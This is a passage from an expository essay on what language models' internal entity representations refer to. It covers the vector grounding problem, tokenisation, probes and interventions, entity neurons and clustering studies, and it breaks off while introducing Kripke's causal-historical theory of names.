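# What determines what a language model's internal representations of entities refer to

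## What would it mean for a state inside a language model to refer to something?

A language model is a program that computes, for a stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. To produce these probabilities, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and some groups of these numbers respond to particular people, places, organisations or objects. Philosophers call such particular things entities, as opposed to kinds (cities in general) or properties (being crowded). A group of numbers that responds to an entity is naturally described as the model's representation of it, though it is disputed whether this description is right and what would make it right.

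Suppose researchers find that a vector, or list of numbers, is active inside a model when a prompt mentions Paris. The vector might be about the city, the string of letters "Paris", the way writers use that word, or what people believe about the city. It might also be about nothing, and only be a step in the process that turns text into more text.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The cuts may not fall where a linguist would put them. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". The tokeniser does not distinguish a city's name from any other string of letters.

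The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A token always starts with the same vector, so "Paris" has the same starting vector in a sentence about the French government as in one about the Trojan War. The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted combination of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more in context. After some layers, the two occurrences of "Paris" have different vectors because "parliament" was near one and "Helen" was near the other. An activation vector is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

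What the layers do to the vectors depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and developers set the weights by training. In pre-training they feed the model text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words of it, and have it predict each token from the tokens before:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, an algorithm compares each of the model's predictions with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. The resulting model can continue text plausibly but is poor at following instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on prompts paired with suitable replies, then adjust it again using people's rankings of its answers. Pretraining and fine-tuning reward different things, since a continuation can match the training text perfectly and still be a bad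 or false answer.

A language model's pre-training objective alone does not settle whether a state inside the model is about something, such as a city. Some people conclude from pre-training that a model only predicts tokens, so no state inside it could be about a city. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores later fine-tuning, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. A model might have come to track Paris as a means of predicting what people write about Paris, or it might not have.

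### Finding a state that responds to Paris

Vectors are positions in a space, usually one with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and both closeness and direction in that space carry information. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which approaches 1 as they come to point the same way. In an illustration from Millière and Buckner's 2024 primer, the vectors for "age" and "epoch" lie close together and the vector for "coffee" lies far from both. Word2Vec, an early word-vector model from 2013, became known for an example involving direction. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding the vector for "woman" to the vector for "king" and subtracting the vector for "man" gives a result near "queen".

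A feature is a direction, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable thing. If *u* is a feature's direction, with length 1, and *h* is an activation vector, the feature's strength is the dot product *u·h*. The Paris vector can be pictured as a direction for which *u·h* is large when the prompt mentions Paris and close to zero otherwise.

A common tool for finding such a state is the probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. Researchers would collect prompts, some about Paris and some not, record the activation vector *h* for each at a chosen layer, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the Paris prompts and negative for the others. If the probe also correctly sorts prompts it was not fitted on, the layer carries information about whether a prompt is about Paris. This is only a correlation, however, because the model may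 not use that information in anything it later does.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation vector during the computation and observe the output. For instance, replacing *h* with *h* − (*u·h*)*u* removes the Paris component and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stops completing "The Louvre is in" with "Paris", while its answers on other subjects stay the same, the component helped produce that completion. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

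A Paris vector could pass both tests and still leave it unclear what the vector refers to. Well-chosen prompts can rule out some candidates. If the vector is active at "the capital of France", which doesn't contain the word "Paris", and inactive at "Paris abducted Helen", it is not responding to the string. It is much harder to determine whether the vector refers to the city or to the established way people write about it, because prompts and outputs are all text, and the two candidates vary together in nearly everything the model receives.

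### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as the ink on a map, a pattern of neural firing or, here, a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents. Probes and interventions are good at identifying vehicles. Anyone with access to the model can print out the numbers in the Paris vector, but those numbers are the vehicle, not the city it represents.

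Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing it is about, its referent. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and so arguably does a map of Paris, as the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A semantic theory pairs words with their referents, while a metasemantic theory explains why a word has the referent it has, rather than another or none. Nobody disputes that the word "Paris" refers to the city, only why it does. But it is unclear what a language model's Paris vector refers to, if anything, and no dictionary of vectors exists to settle the question, so answering it requires a metasemantic theory.

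Any theory of what a state represents has to allow for error, because a state can be about something and still get it wrong. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges also fire at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. The cells then represent edges that aren't there. Such errors are hard to explain if a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose that flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and that occasionally a bee causes it too. The state would then be about flies-or-bees, and the frog would never make a mistake. Similarly, a Paris vector that sometimes becomes active at descriptions of Lyon would represent Paris-or-Lyon and never be wrong. Because correlation alone can't account for mistakes, most theories add some standard for what a state ought to respond to.

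Error also shows most clearly how the five candidates for the Paris vector differ. A museum might move from Paris to Lyon after the developers have gathered their training text, while the model, with its Paris vector active, goes on writing that the museum is in Paris. If the vector is about the city, the model is wrong about the city. If it is about the use of the word, the model has made no mistake, because the training text does put the museum's name and "Paris" together. The model has also made no mistake if the vector is about what people believe, since the writers believed the museum was in Paris at the time. If the vector is about the string, it makes no claim about museums, and could be wrong only by being active when the letters are absent or inactive when they are present. If the vector is about nothing, a reader who trusts the output will still be misled, but no state inside the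 model will be wrong about Paris.

The list of candidates may be incomplete. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts, because they were shaped by pressures so unlike those that shaped ours. A vector that people label "Paris" might represent the city, the government that sits there and a football club as a single thing for the purpose of prediction.

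### From the Chinese Room to the octopus

The question is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined answering Chinese questions in Chinese by following rules based only on the shapes of the characters. He argued that he would not understand Chinese, and that neither would a computer that did the same.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, drew from this a question about symbols rather than understanding. The symbols in a book have meaning because readers give it to them. Harnad asked whether a machine's symbols could have meaning that does not depend on the meanings in our heads. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters leads to more strings and never to what any of them means. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks a language. Cryptologists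 manage something like it with ancient scripts, which Harnad attributed to their knowledge of a first language and their experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and that a machine that handles only symbols is in that position.

Harnad's own solution was to ground symbols in perception. Elementary symbols would name categories, and the system would identify the members of a category by features it had learned to detect in its sensory input. For example, a horse casts many shapes on the retina. A learned detector finds what those shapes have in common, and the symbol "horse" is connected to that detector. Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to learning such detectors. A language model is a neural network, but it learns from text, which is made up of the kind of symbols that Harnad wanted networks to ground.

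Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020, with a story that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. It has never encountered the coconuts or trees mentioned in the messages. The castaways find its replies meaningful, and the story suggests that all of that meaning comes from the castaways.

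Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to be exposed when asked how to build a coconut catapult. It has never encountered the objects involved, so they thought it would fail to give a suitable answer. That part of the argument is now weaker, because models routinely give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore assume that the castaways may never notice the swap. This makes the story harder to dismiss, because even a fluent octopus has had no contact with coconuts. The story is still an appeal to intuition, though, and it barely specifies which relation to coconuts is missing. The octopus's statistics do come from people who handled coconuts, and one of the main disputes is whether that indirect link contributes anything to reference.

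The shape of one of Harnad's symbols is arbitrary, whereas training places a vector near the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this difference is enough to make vectors refer, because a vector's place among other vectors reflects patterns in language, and the machine may just be relating numbers to other numbers instead of symbols to other symbols. They call the resulting difficulty the vector grounding problem: how could a vector that the model handles purely by arithmetic come to refer to something in the world, without borrowing its meaning from an interpreter? A photocopier doesn't raise this problem, because a person wrote the page and meant something by it, but much of what a model writes has never been written before.

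### Five things called grounding

Researchers often say that models need "grounding", but they mean different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings. The journal version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), describes one of these, referential grounding, as "the connection between a representation and its worldly referent". For the Paris vector, this would be whatever connects the vector to the city.

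Sensorimotor grounding links a representation to representations of perception and movement within the same system. The concept of football might depend on stored patterns for kicking a ball and for the look of a pitch. A model that also processes images might link its Paris vector to a state that responds to pictures of the Eiffel Tower. Relational grounding links a word to other words. Part of knowing what "bachelor" means, for instance, is knowing that bachelors are unmarried. Statistical closeness also counts, so the Paris vector has relational grounding if it is in the right position relative to the vectors for "France" and "Seine".

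Communicative grounding, a term from the study of conversation, is how speakers check that they have understood each other, as when a user writes "I meant Paris, Texas." Epistemic grounding connects an expression to a store of facts. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up a patient's symptoms in a base of medical rules, and a chatbot does something similar when it retrieves a database entry on Paris.

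In a 2025 revision of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rule out all but one of the kinds of grounding on the list. Linking the Paris vector to a state that responds to pictures connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain how the second came to be about a tower in France. Links to other words have the same problem. They may be enough for a word like "and", whose meaning is arguably just the inferences it permits, but "and" doesn't stand for an object. Two people can agree on a shared meaning only if their own thoughts and words already have meanings, and we would need to explain how database entries refer, just as we do for the vector. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding connects representations to the things they are about, rather than to other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts this conclusion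 but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

Harnad disagrees in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), his reply to the preprint. He agrees that grounding is a connection between words and their referents, but he thinks the connection lies in a capacity. For example, "apples" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples. He estimates that a minimum of around 1,000 words must be grounded in something other than words, and that definitions could then supply the rest of the dictionary. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he adds that senses without movement would not be enough.

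The elimination argument does not apply to Harnad's proposal in this form, because picking up an apple is not a relation between two representations. But the inner state that guides the hand could be about the apple or about the pattern of light the apple throws on the retina, and skilled handling of the apple is compatible with both. The same problem arises for the Paris vector. The elimination argument does show that a link from one representation to another is never enough on its own to determine what a representation refers to. Such links may still contribute, and one of the accounts below gives them a large role.

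Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) observe, as Millière and Buckner report, that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. They argue that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts rather than from reference, and text contains plenty of evidence about such roles. This may be a good account of "justice", but it is less helpful for "Paris", because it doesn't explain why the concept is tied to one city rather than to any other that might fit the same role.

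### Reference, understanding and four answers

The vector grounding problem is whether a language model's internal states are about things in the world. This is separate from whether the model understands what it writes, which was Searle's question, and from whether it has a mind or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system could have states that are about things without understanding, a mind or consciousness. Similarly, one can say that edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex represent edges without supposing that a cell understands anything. People easily confuse aboutness with understanding. For example, a reader of the Brains Blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but the account claims neither that correlation is enough for content nor that content is enough for understanding.

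There are four main views of what could make the Paris vector refer to Paris. On the inheritance view, it refers to the city because the model learned the name from human writers, whose use of it traces back through earlier speakers to the city itself. On the structural view, it refers to the city because its relations to the model's other states mirror the city's relations to other places and things. On the training-history view, which Coelho Mollo and Millière defend and apply to present-day models, the vector refers to the city if training preserved it because it carried information about the city. Interpretationists hold that the vector refers to the city if taking it to do so makes the most sense of the model's behaviour.

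## Where in a model is a person, place or object represented?

Suppose a language model reads "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and must predict the next word. A tokeniser might split the name into "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", none of which refers to the bridge on its own. The model has to combine these tokens into a state that distinguishes this bridge from others, then use that state to produce "San Francisco". Researchers have traced both steps by reading and altering activation vectors.

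### From three tokens to one state

Besides attention, each layer of the model has a second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the incoming vector, and the better the match, the more it adds of a fixed vector of its own. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector it received:

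xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here xᵢ(ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, aᵢ(ℓ) is what attention contributes and mᵢ(ℓ) is what the MLP contributes.

Attention in these models runs only from a token to the tokens before it. The vector for "Golden" therefore can't include information from the token "Gate", and "Bridge" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. This is why most researchers look for an entity's representation at the last token of its name.

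Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined that position in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". To see what a vector contained, they applied the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities, and looked at the 50 most probable tokens. At a late layer of GPT-2, the tokens for the "Iron Man" vector included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark", none of which is part of the name.

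Geva and colleagues then measured what share of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the same subject. In GPT-2, the share was about 4% for the average of the name's starting vectors. At the last token of the name, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore supply most of what the model adds to a name, in a process the researchers call enrichment.

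The count measures which words Wikipedia uses near a name, not facts about the thing named. An enriched state is a set of associations, some of which are wrong for the entity. For example, GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, gave "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

### Reading a fact from the state

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the end of the prompt, which in our example is the vector for "of". Information about the bridge has to get there from "Bridge", and only attention can move it. Geva and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the name for several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which specifies the question, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers.

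The order suggests that, in our example, the vector for "of" first takes up the information that the missing word is a city. It then attends to "Bridge", whose vector the early MLPs have already enriched, and attention picks out the association that fits. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was already the top token in at least one attention update to the last token. In the entity's own vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it rather than just copying the strongest association.

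Later work suggests that the selection is more complicated. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes three kinds of head in prompts of the form "… plays the sport of". Subject heads attend mostly to the name and extract attributes of the person, including ones irrelevant to the question. Relation heads attend mostly to the words that specify the question and do not favour the correct answer over others of the same type. Mixed heads do both. The correct answer scores highest because the heads' contributions add up. On this account, one head might raise the scores of several words associated with the Golden Gate Bridge while another raises the scores of city names in general, and both would raise the score of "San Francisco".

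All of this concerns entities that the model learned about in training, and not characters that a prompt introduces for the first time.

### Turning an entity on and off

The best-known representation of a single entity is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and described in May 2024. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features out of millions. The bridge feature was active when a text mentioned the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

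The demonstration showed that researchers could find a state for one landmark and use it to change what the model wrote, but not how many entities have such a state or how much the model relies on it at ordinary strength. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment, from 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues took features for California from one prompt and inserted them into a prompt about Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

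Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such states more systematically, and looked for them in single neurons. Their title alludes to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron in the brain that responds to one particular person. They took 200 well-known entities and seven models, and gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron they measured the activation z at the last token of the name, relative to its activation on general prompts, and computed a score:

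S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scored highly if it was strongly active for the entity whatever the prompt asked about. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate "entity cell". In the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the 28 layers.

To test whether the model depends on a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by a negative number, a method they call negative ablation. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model still wrote fluently. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test. Negative ablation is a harsher test than switching a cell off, because it makes the cell add the reverse of its usual vector. This pushes the model's state away from Obama, so the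 drop to 0.123 overstates how much of the recall normally depends on that cell.

In the opposite test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over entities, and activated one cell. They scored 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. With the right cell active, a correct answer was among the five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of the questions. The rate was 1.8% with the average vector alone, and also 1.8% with a different entity's cell active. The 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

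Both effects were much weaker in models from other developers. The next table shows Yona and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B and four of these models. An entity counts as restored if activating its cell brings the answer's probability back to at least 30% of its value with the name present, and works clearly better than the controls.

| Model | Entities, of 200, that pass the amnesia test | Of these, entities restored by activating the cell |
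|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also harmed recall of the control entity, so the amnesia was not specific to one person. Qwen3-8B, a later model in the Qwen family, also gave weaker results than Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning made little difference, since Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. The evidence for single-neuron entity cells is therefore good for one model, but other models may spread the information over many neurons.

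Yona and colleagues believe that the cells encode an entity's identity rather than the letters of its name. They found the same cell for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. But in their list of cells, Troy and Helen of Troy also share a cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. These cells may therefore respond to the last word, in whatever spelling, more than to the entity that the full name refers to.

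### Carrying the state over to another question

If later layers could use the same entity state to answer any question about the entity, then changing that state should have the right effect whatever the question is. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of entities. For example, they replaced SLIB with JDeveloper, another piece of software, in one question and recorded how the vectors halfway through the model changed. They then added this change to the vectors for a different question about SLIB and compared the result with that of replacing the name directly.

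The change partly carried over. Predictions based on it had 45% less error than predictions that assumed no effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 49% less in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-2-2B the reduction was 22%, but it rose to 58–68% when the researchers restored a marker that normally starts the model's input.

In these small models, the replacement mostly carried over a general shift. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle and its programming language is Java, so the replacement should move the answer to one question towards "Oracle Corporation" and the answer to the other towards "Java". The transferred change tended to push both answers in the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, it removed half of the overall error but increased the error in the question-specific part by about 11%.

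That doesn't refute the index-card picture. The models gave very low probabilities to the answers that Chen and colleagues scored, so many of the cards may have held little information. Chen and colleagues also found that a change recorded without reference to either question reduced the question-specific error more than random changes did. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which the question helps determine what the model reads from the entity's state. But it means that an experiment can't establish what a state contributes by testing only one question.

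### One entity under several names

The same name can belong to several entities, and one entity can have several names. A model's representations of entities should therefore group mentions by entity, even when the names differ, and separate mentions of different entities that share a name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested this in five models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They collected sentences that mention known entities, recorded the vector at the last token of each mention, and measured how well the vectors formed one cluster per entity. A score of 1 means that each cluster contains all the mentions of one entity and no others.

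For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. In the first layers of Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by layer 8 they were clearly separate. For entities with several names, the models scored lower, between 0.66 and 0.8. The hardest cases were names with very few letters in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same Spanish basketball team. The clusters were clearest about a fifth of the way through the layers, which roughly agrees with where Yona and colleagues found their cells.

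Two choices made the clusters easier to find. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector from the second mention, so that it could reflect words that come after the name. They also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions, using the correct labels to find the dimensions that best separate the entities. The results show that the information is available in the vectors, but it may not appear as clearly when a model reads a sentence once and no labels are used.

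Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, reports that Morand and colleagues (2025) reconstructed names from the vectors of mentions. They found that the middle layers worked best and that an entity's frequency mattered. The model's input included the name, though, so its spelling could have helped. Cárdenas Piepereit removed this possibility by giving three small models a description without the name, such as a definition of a household object. He then compared the resulting state with the state the model computes when given the name.

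His 200 items were common nouns, so the study concerns kinds of object rather than particular ones. For each item, he took the states produced by the correct name and ten other names, and ranked them by how close they were to the state produced by the description. A score of 1 means the correct name always came first, and chance is about 0.27. At the best layer, the three models scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91. By this measure, a description brings the model into a state close to the one the name produces.

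Cárdenas Piepereit also copied a single vector from the end of the description prompt into another prompt and checked whether the name became more probable. Halfway through the layers, this made the name at most about 1.2 times as probable as copying a vector from an unrelated description did, and no more probable than copying one from a similar object. Three quarters of the way through, it made the name roughly 100 times or more as probable as a vector from an unrelated description did. Copying the vectors for the whole description worked at much earlier layers, but that comes close to copying the description itself. There seem to be layers where a researcher can recognise the object from one vector, but copying that vector can't yet make the model name it.

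Different scripts are a harder test. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names belong to the same person, such as a singer's usual name and her birth name, using 601 matching pairs in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. In both scripts, it rejected almost all pairs of names that belonged to different people. In a smaller test in Malayalam, which has its own script and belongs to another language family, the recognition rate for matching pairs was 5.3%.

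This result is compatible with the Paris cell, which Yona and colleagues found in several scripts in the same model. A state that unites the names of a famous city doesn't guarantee a similar state for every person. Paris is among the most frequently mentioned places in the world, and its names in different scripts are versions of one name. Gopal and colleagues asked about aliases, many of which the model may have seen rarely in Devanagari.

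### Why decoding a state does not show that the model uses it

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, says it is not obvious what a successful probe shows. A probe could probably detect from the vector at "Bridge" that "Golden Gate Bridge" has three words, but we would not conclude that the model used the word count to find San Francisco.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify such claims by the evidence they need. A probe supports only a claim of correlation, and an intervention only a claim about its effect on the prompts tested. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt if the vector had been different needs stronger evidence still. A correlation could also come from an earlier layer that influences both the vector and the behaviour. They are also wary of features from sparse autoencoders, because more than one description of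 a feature can predict when it is active.

The experiment by Gopal and colleagues shows how easily a probe can mislead. They fitted a probe to the vector at the second name, using only pairs in Latin letters. It sorted Devanagari pairs into matching and non-matching with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 0.933. The model's own answers reached only 0.525, where chance is 0.5. This makes it look as though the model had the information but did not use it.

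However, a simple classifier that received only five measures of how alike the two names looked also scored 0.933, so the probe might have been detecting similar spelling. When the researchers chose non-matching names that looked more alike, a probe scored 0.908 and the classifier 0.796, which suggests that spelling is not the whole explanation. Adding one constant to the model's preference for "yes" raised the accuracy of its own answers to 0.879, so most of the information had reached the output, but the threshold for "yes" was too high.

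Interventions can also mislead, because a vector can change a model's answer without identifying the person. For matching pairs that the model had wrongly rejected, Gopal and colleagues replaced the vector at the second name with one from the same question in Latin letters, which shifted the model's output towards "yes", the correct answer. If this worked because the new vector identified the person, a vector from a different person should have worked less well. It did for questions in Marathi, but in Hindi and English the difference was too small to rule out chance, and the samples had only 12 to 24 pairs. A single vector learned from other people, with no information about the person in question, still raised accuracy on matching pairs in Marathi from 6.5% to 33.5%. Much of that gain came from making "yes" more likely in general.

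### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for judging whether part of a model represents a property of its input. A set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses this information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

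Harding measures information as the amount by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z of the input when the activation h is unknown, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains when h is known. The difference is the amount of information h carries about Z, and a probe that predicts Z on new examples shows that this amount is above some level. To show that the model uses the information, researchers must remove it and find that the model performs worse. They don't know how the later layers read the activation, so Harding asks them to reduce the information available to every plausible probe while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. An activation misrepresents the input when it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. Harding's example is a model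 that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B meets these criteria fairly well. Its activity carries information about whether a prompt is about Obama, even when the spelling changes. The amnesia, the questions about X and the controls provide evidence that the model uses this information, although a multiplier of −3 also changes the vector in other ways. The questions about X also show how the cell could misrepresent, since the later layers process X as if it were Obama when the cell is active.

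The cell for Troy is a harder case. If it represents the city, its activity at "Helen of Troy" is an error. But it could equally represent anything whose name ends in "Troy", and then its activity is not an error. This is the same problem as with the frog that sees a bee. Harding's criteria do not solve it, because a researcher has to specify the property before testing for it.

The clusters found by Sakata and colleagues meet only the information criterion. A probe could identify the entity from the 20 dimensions with a score of about 0.9. Models also predicted words better when the clusters were further apart, but this correlation doesn't show that the models use the clusters. To show that, researchers would have to move the vector for a mention of Georgia the state into the cluster for the country and see whether the model started writing about Tbilisi. The experiment would also help test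 for misrepresentation, by showing whether later layers process one Georgia as the other when its vector is in the wrong cluster.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for representation: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour does not have to succeed. For example, someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down will keep getting lost, but is still using a map. Yetman also omits misrepresentation, because he argues that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains behaviour without an account of how the system uses the state. His conditions may be enough to decide whether the Obama cell is a representation, but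 to decide that it is about Obama, we would still need to know what would count as a misrepresentation.

### Several kinds of vehicle

The studies above found entities represented in different places: in a direction, in a single neuron, in a region of the vector space, and in the vectors of several tokens together. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, sees no reason to expect a language model to use only one kind of representation, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these is the real one. Natural languages contain names, sentences and ways of marking a question, and the brain seems to use several kinds of representation too. Mallory also distinguishes what the weights store from what the activation vectors carry while the model is running.

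Mallory argues that both directions and distances can be vehicles of representation. In his view, a relation between two vectors represents something only if the model has an operation that is sensitive to it, so it isn't enough that a researcher can measure the distance. An attention head compares vectors by computing products between them, so the relation between two vectors affects what the model does next. Older recurrent networks compressed the text so far into one vector and had no such operation.

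Mallory distinguishes three formats of representation. In a nominal format, the arrangement of the vehicles has no meaning, as with the numbers that some tokenisers assign to words. In an analogue format, relations between the vehicles mirror relations between the things they stand for. In a structural format, the model also uses those relations in its computations. Corey Maley argues that structural representation is just analogue representation, but Mallory maintains that the relations don't help to represent anything unless the model uses them. Mallory does accept Maley's point that two vehicles may stand for the same thing, so a model might have separate states for Saski Baskonia and Taugrés that refer to one team.

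Entity cells combine more than one of these formats. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cell for Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2 and the cell for Trump is neuron 11948 in layer 1. These numbers don't encode how the two men are related, so a list of the neurons is a nominal format. But each neuron adds a vector, and the positions of those vectors might reflect that both men were presidents. Whether that arrangement is structural depends on what later layers do with it.

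The experiments do not depend on what the Obama cell refers to. If it were about how people use the name "Obama", it would still be active at misspellings, suppressing it would still produce amnesia, and activating it would still produce his wife's name. Harding deliberately avoids the question by letting the researcher choose the task and the property. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text, and Cárdenas Piepereit says that his results concern vehicles, not meaning. For some entities, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, researchers have found a state that responds to the entity and changes what the model writes about it. Something other than the numbers in that state must make the Obama cell about Obama himself, who appears in these experiments only through text.

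## Do a model's states inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text?

Almost nobody alive today met the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, but people can still refer to him because they learned his name from others. On the inheritance view, a language model refers to Peano in much the same way, because it learned his name from text that people wrote. Philosophers have mostly defended this view for the words in a model's output. It is harder to tell whether it also holds for the vectors that produce those words.

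### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

A speaker seems able to use a name to refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who is taking a logic class and has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. On one natural explanation of names, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it, which would make Luke's text a true statement about Gödel. The example counts against that explanation because the text seems to be a false statement about Peano.

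*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) sets out an alternative that Saul Kripke proposed in *Naming and Necessity*. First, someone fixes the referent of a name, as when parents name a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, a person who heard the physicist Richard Feynman's name in a marketplace can refer to him even if they don't remember who mentioned him and can't tell him from another physicist. They can do so because a series of uses, called a causal-historical chain, connects them to Feynman. Kripke added the condition that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

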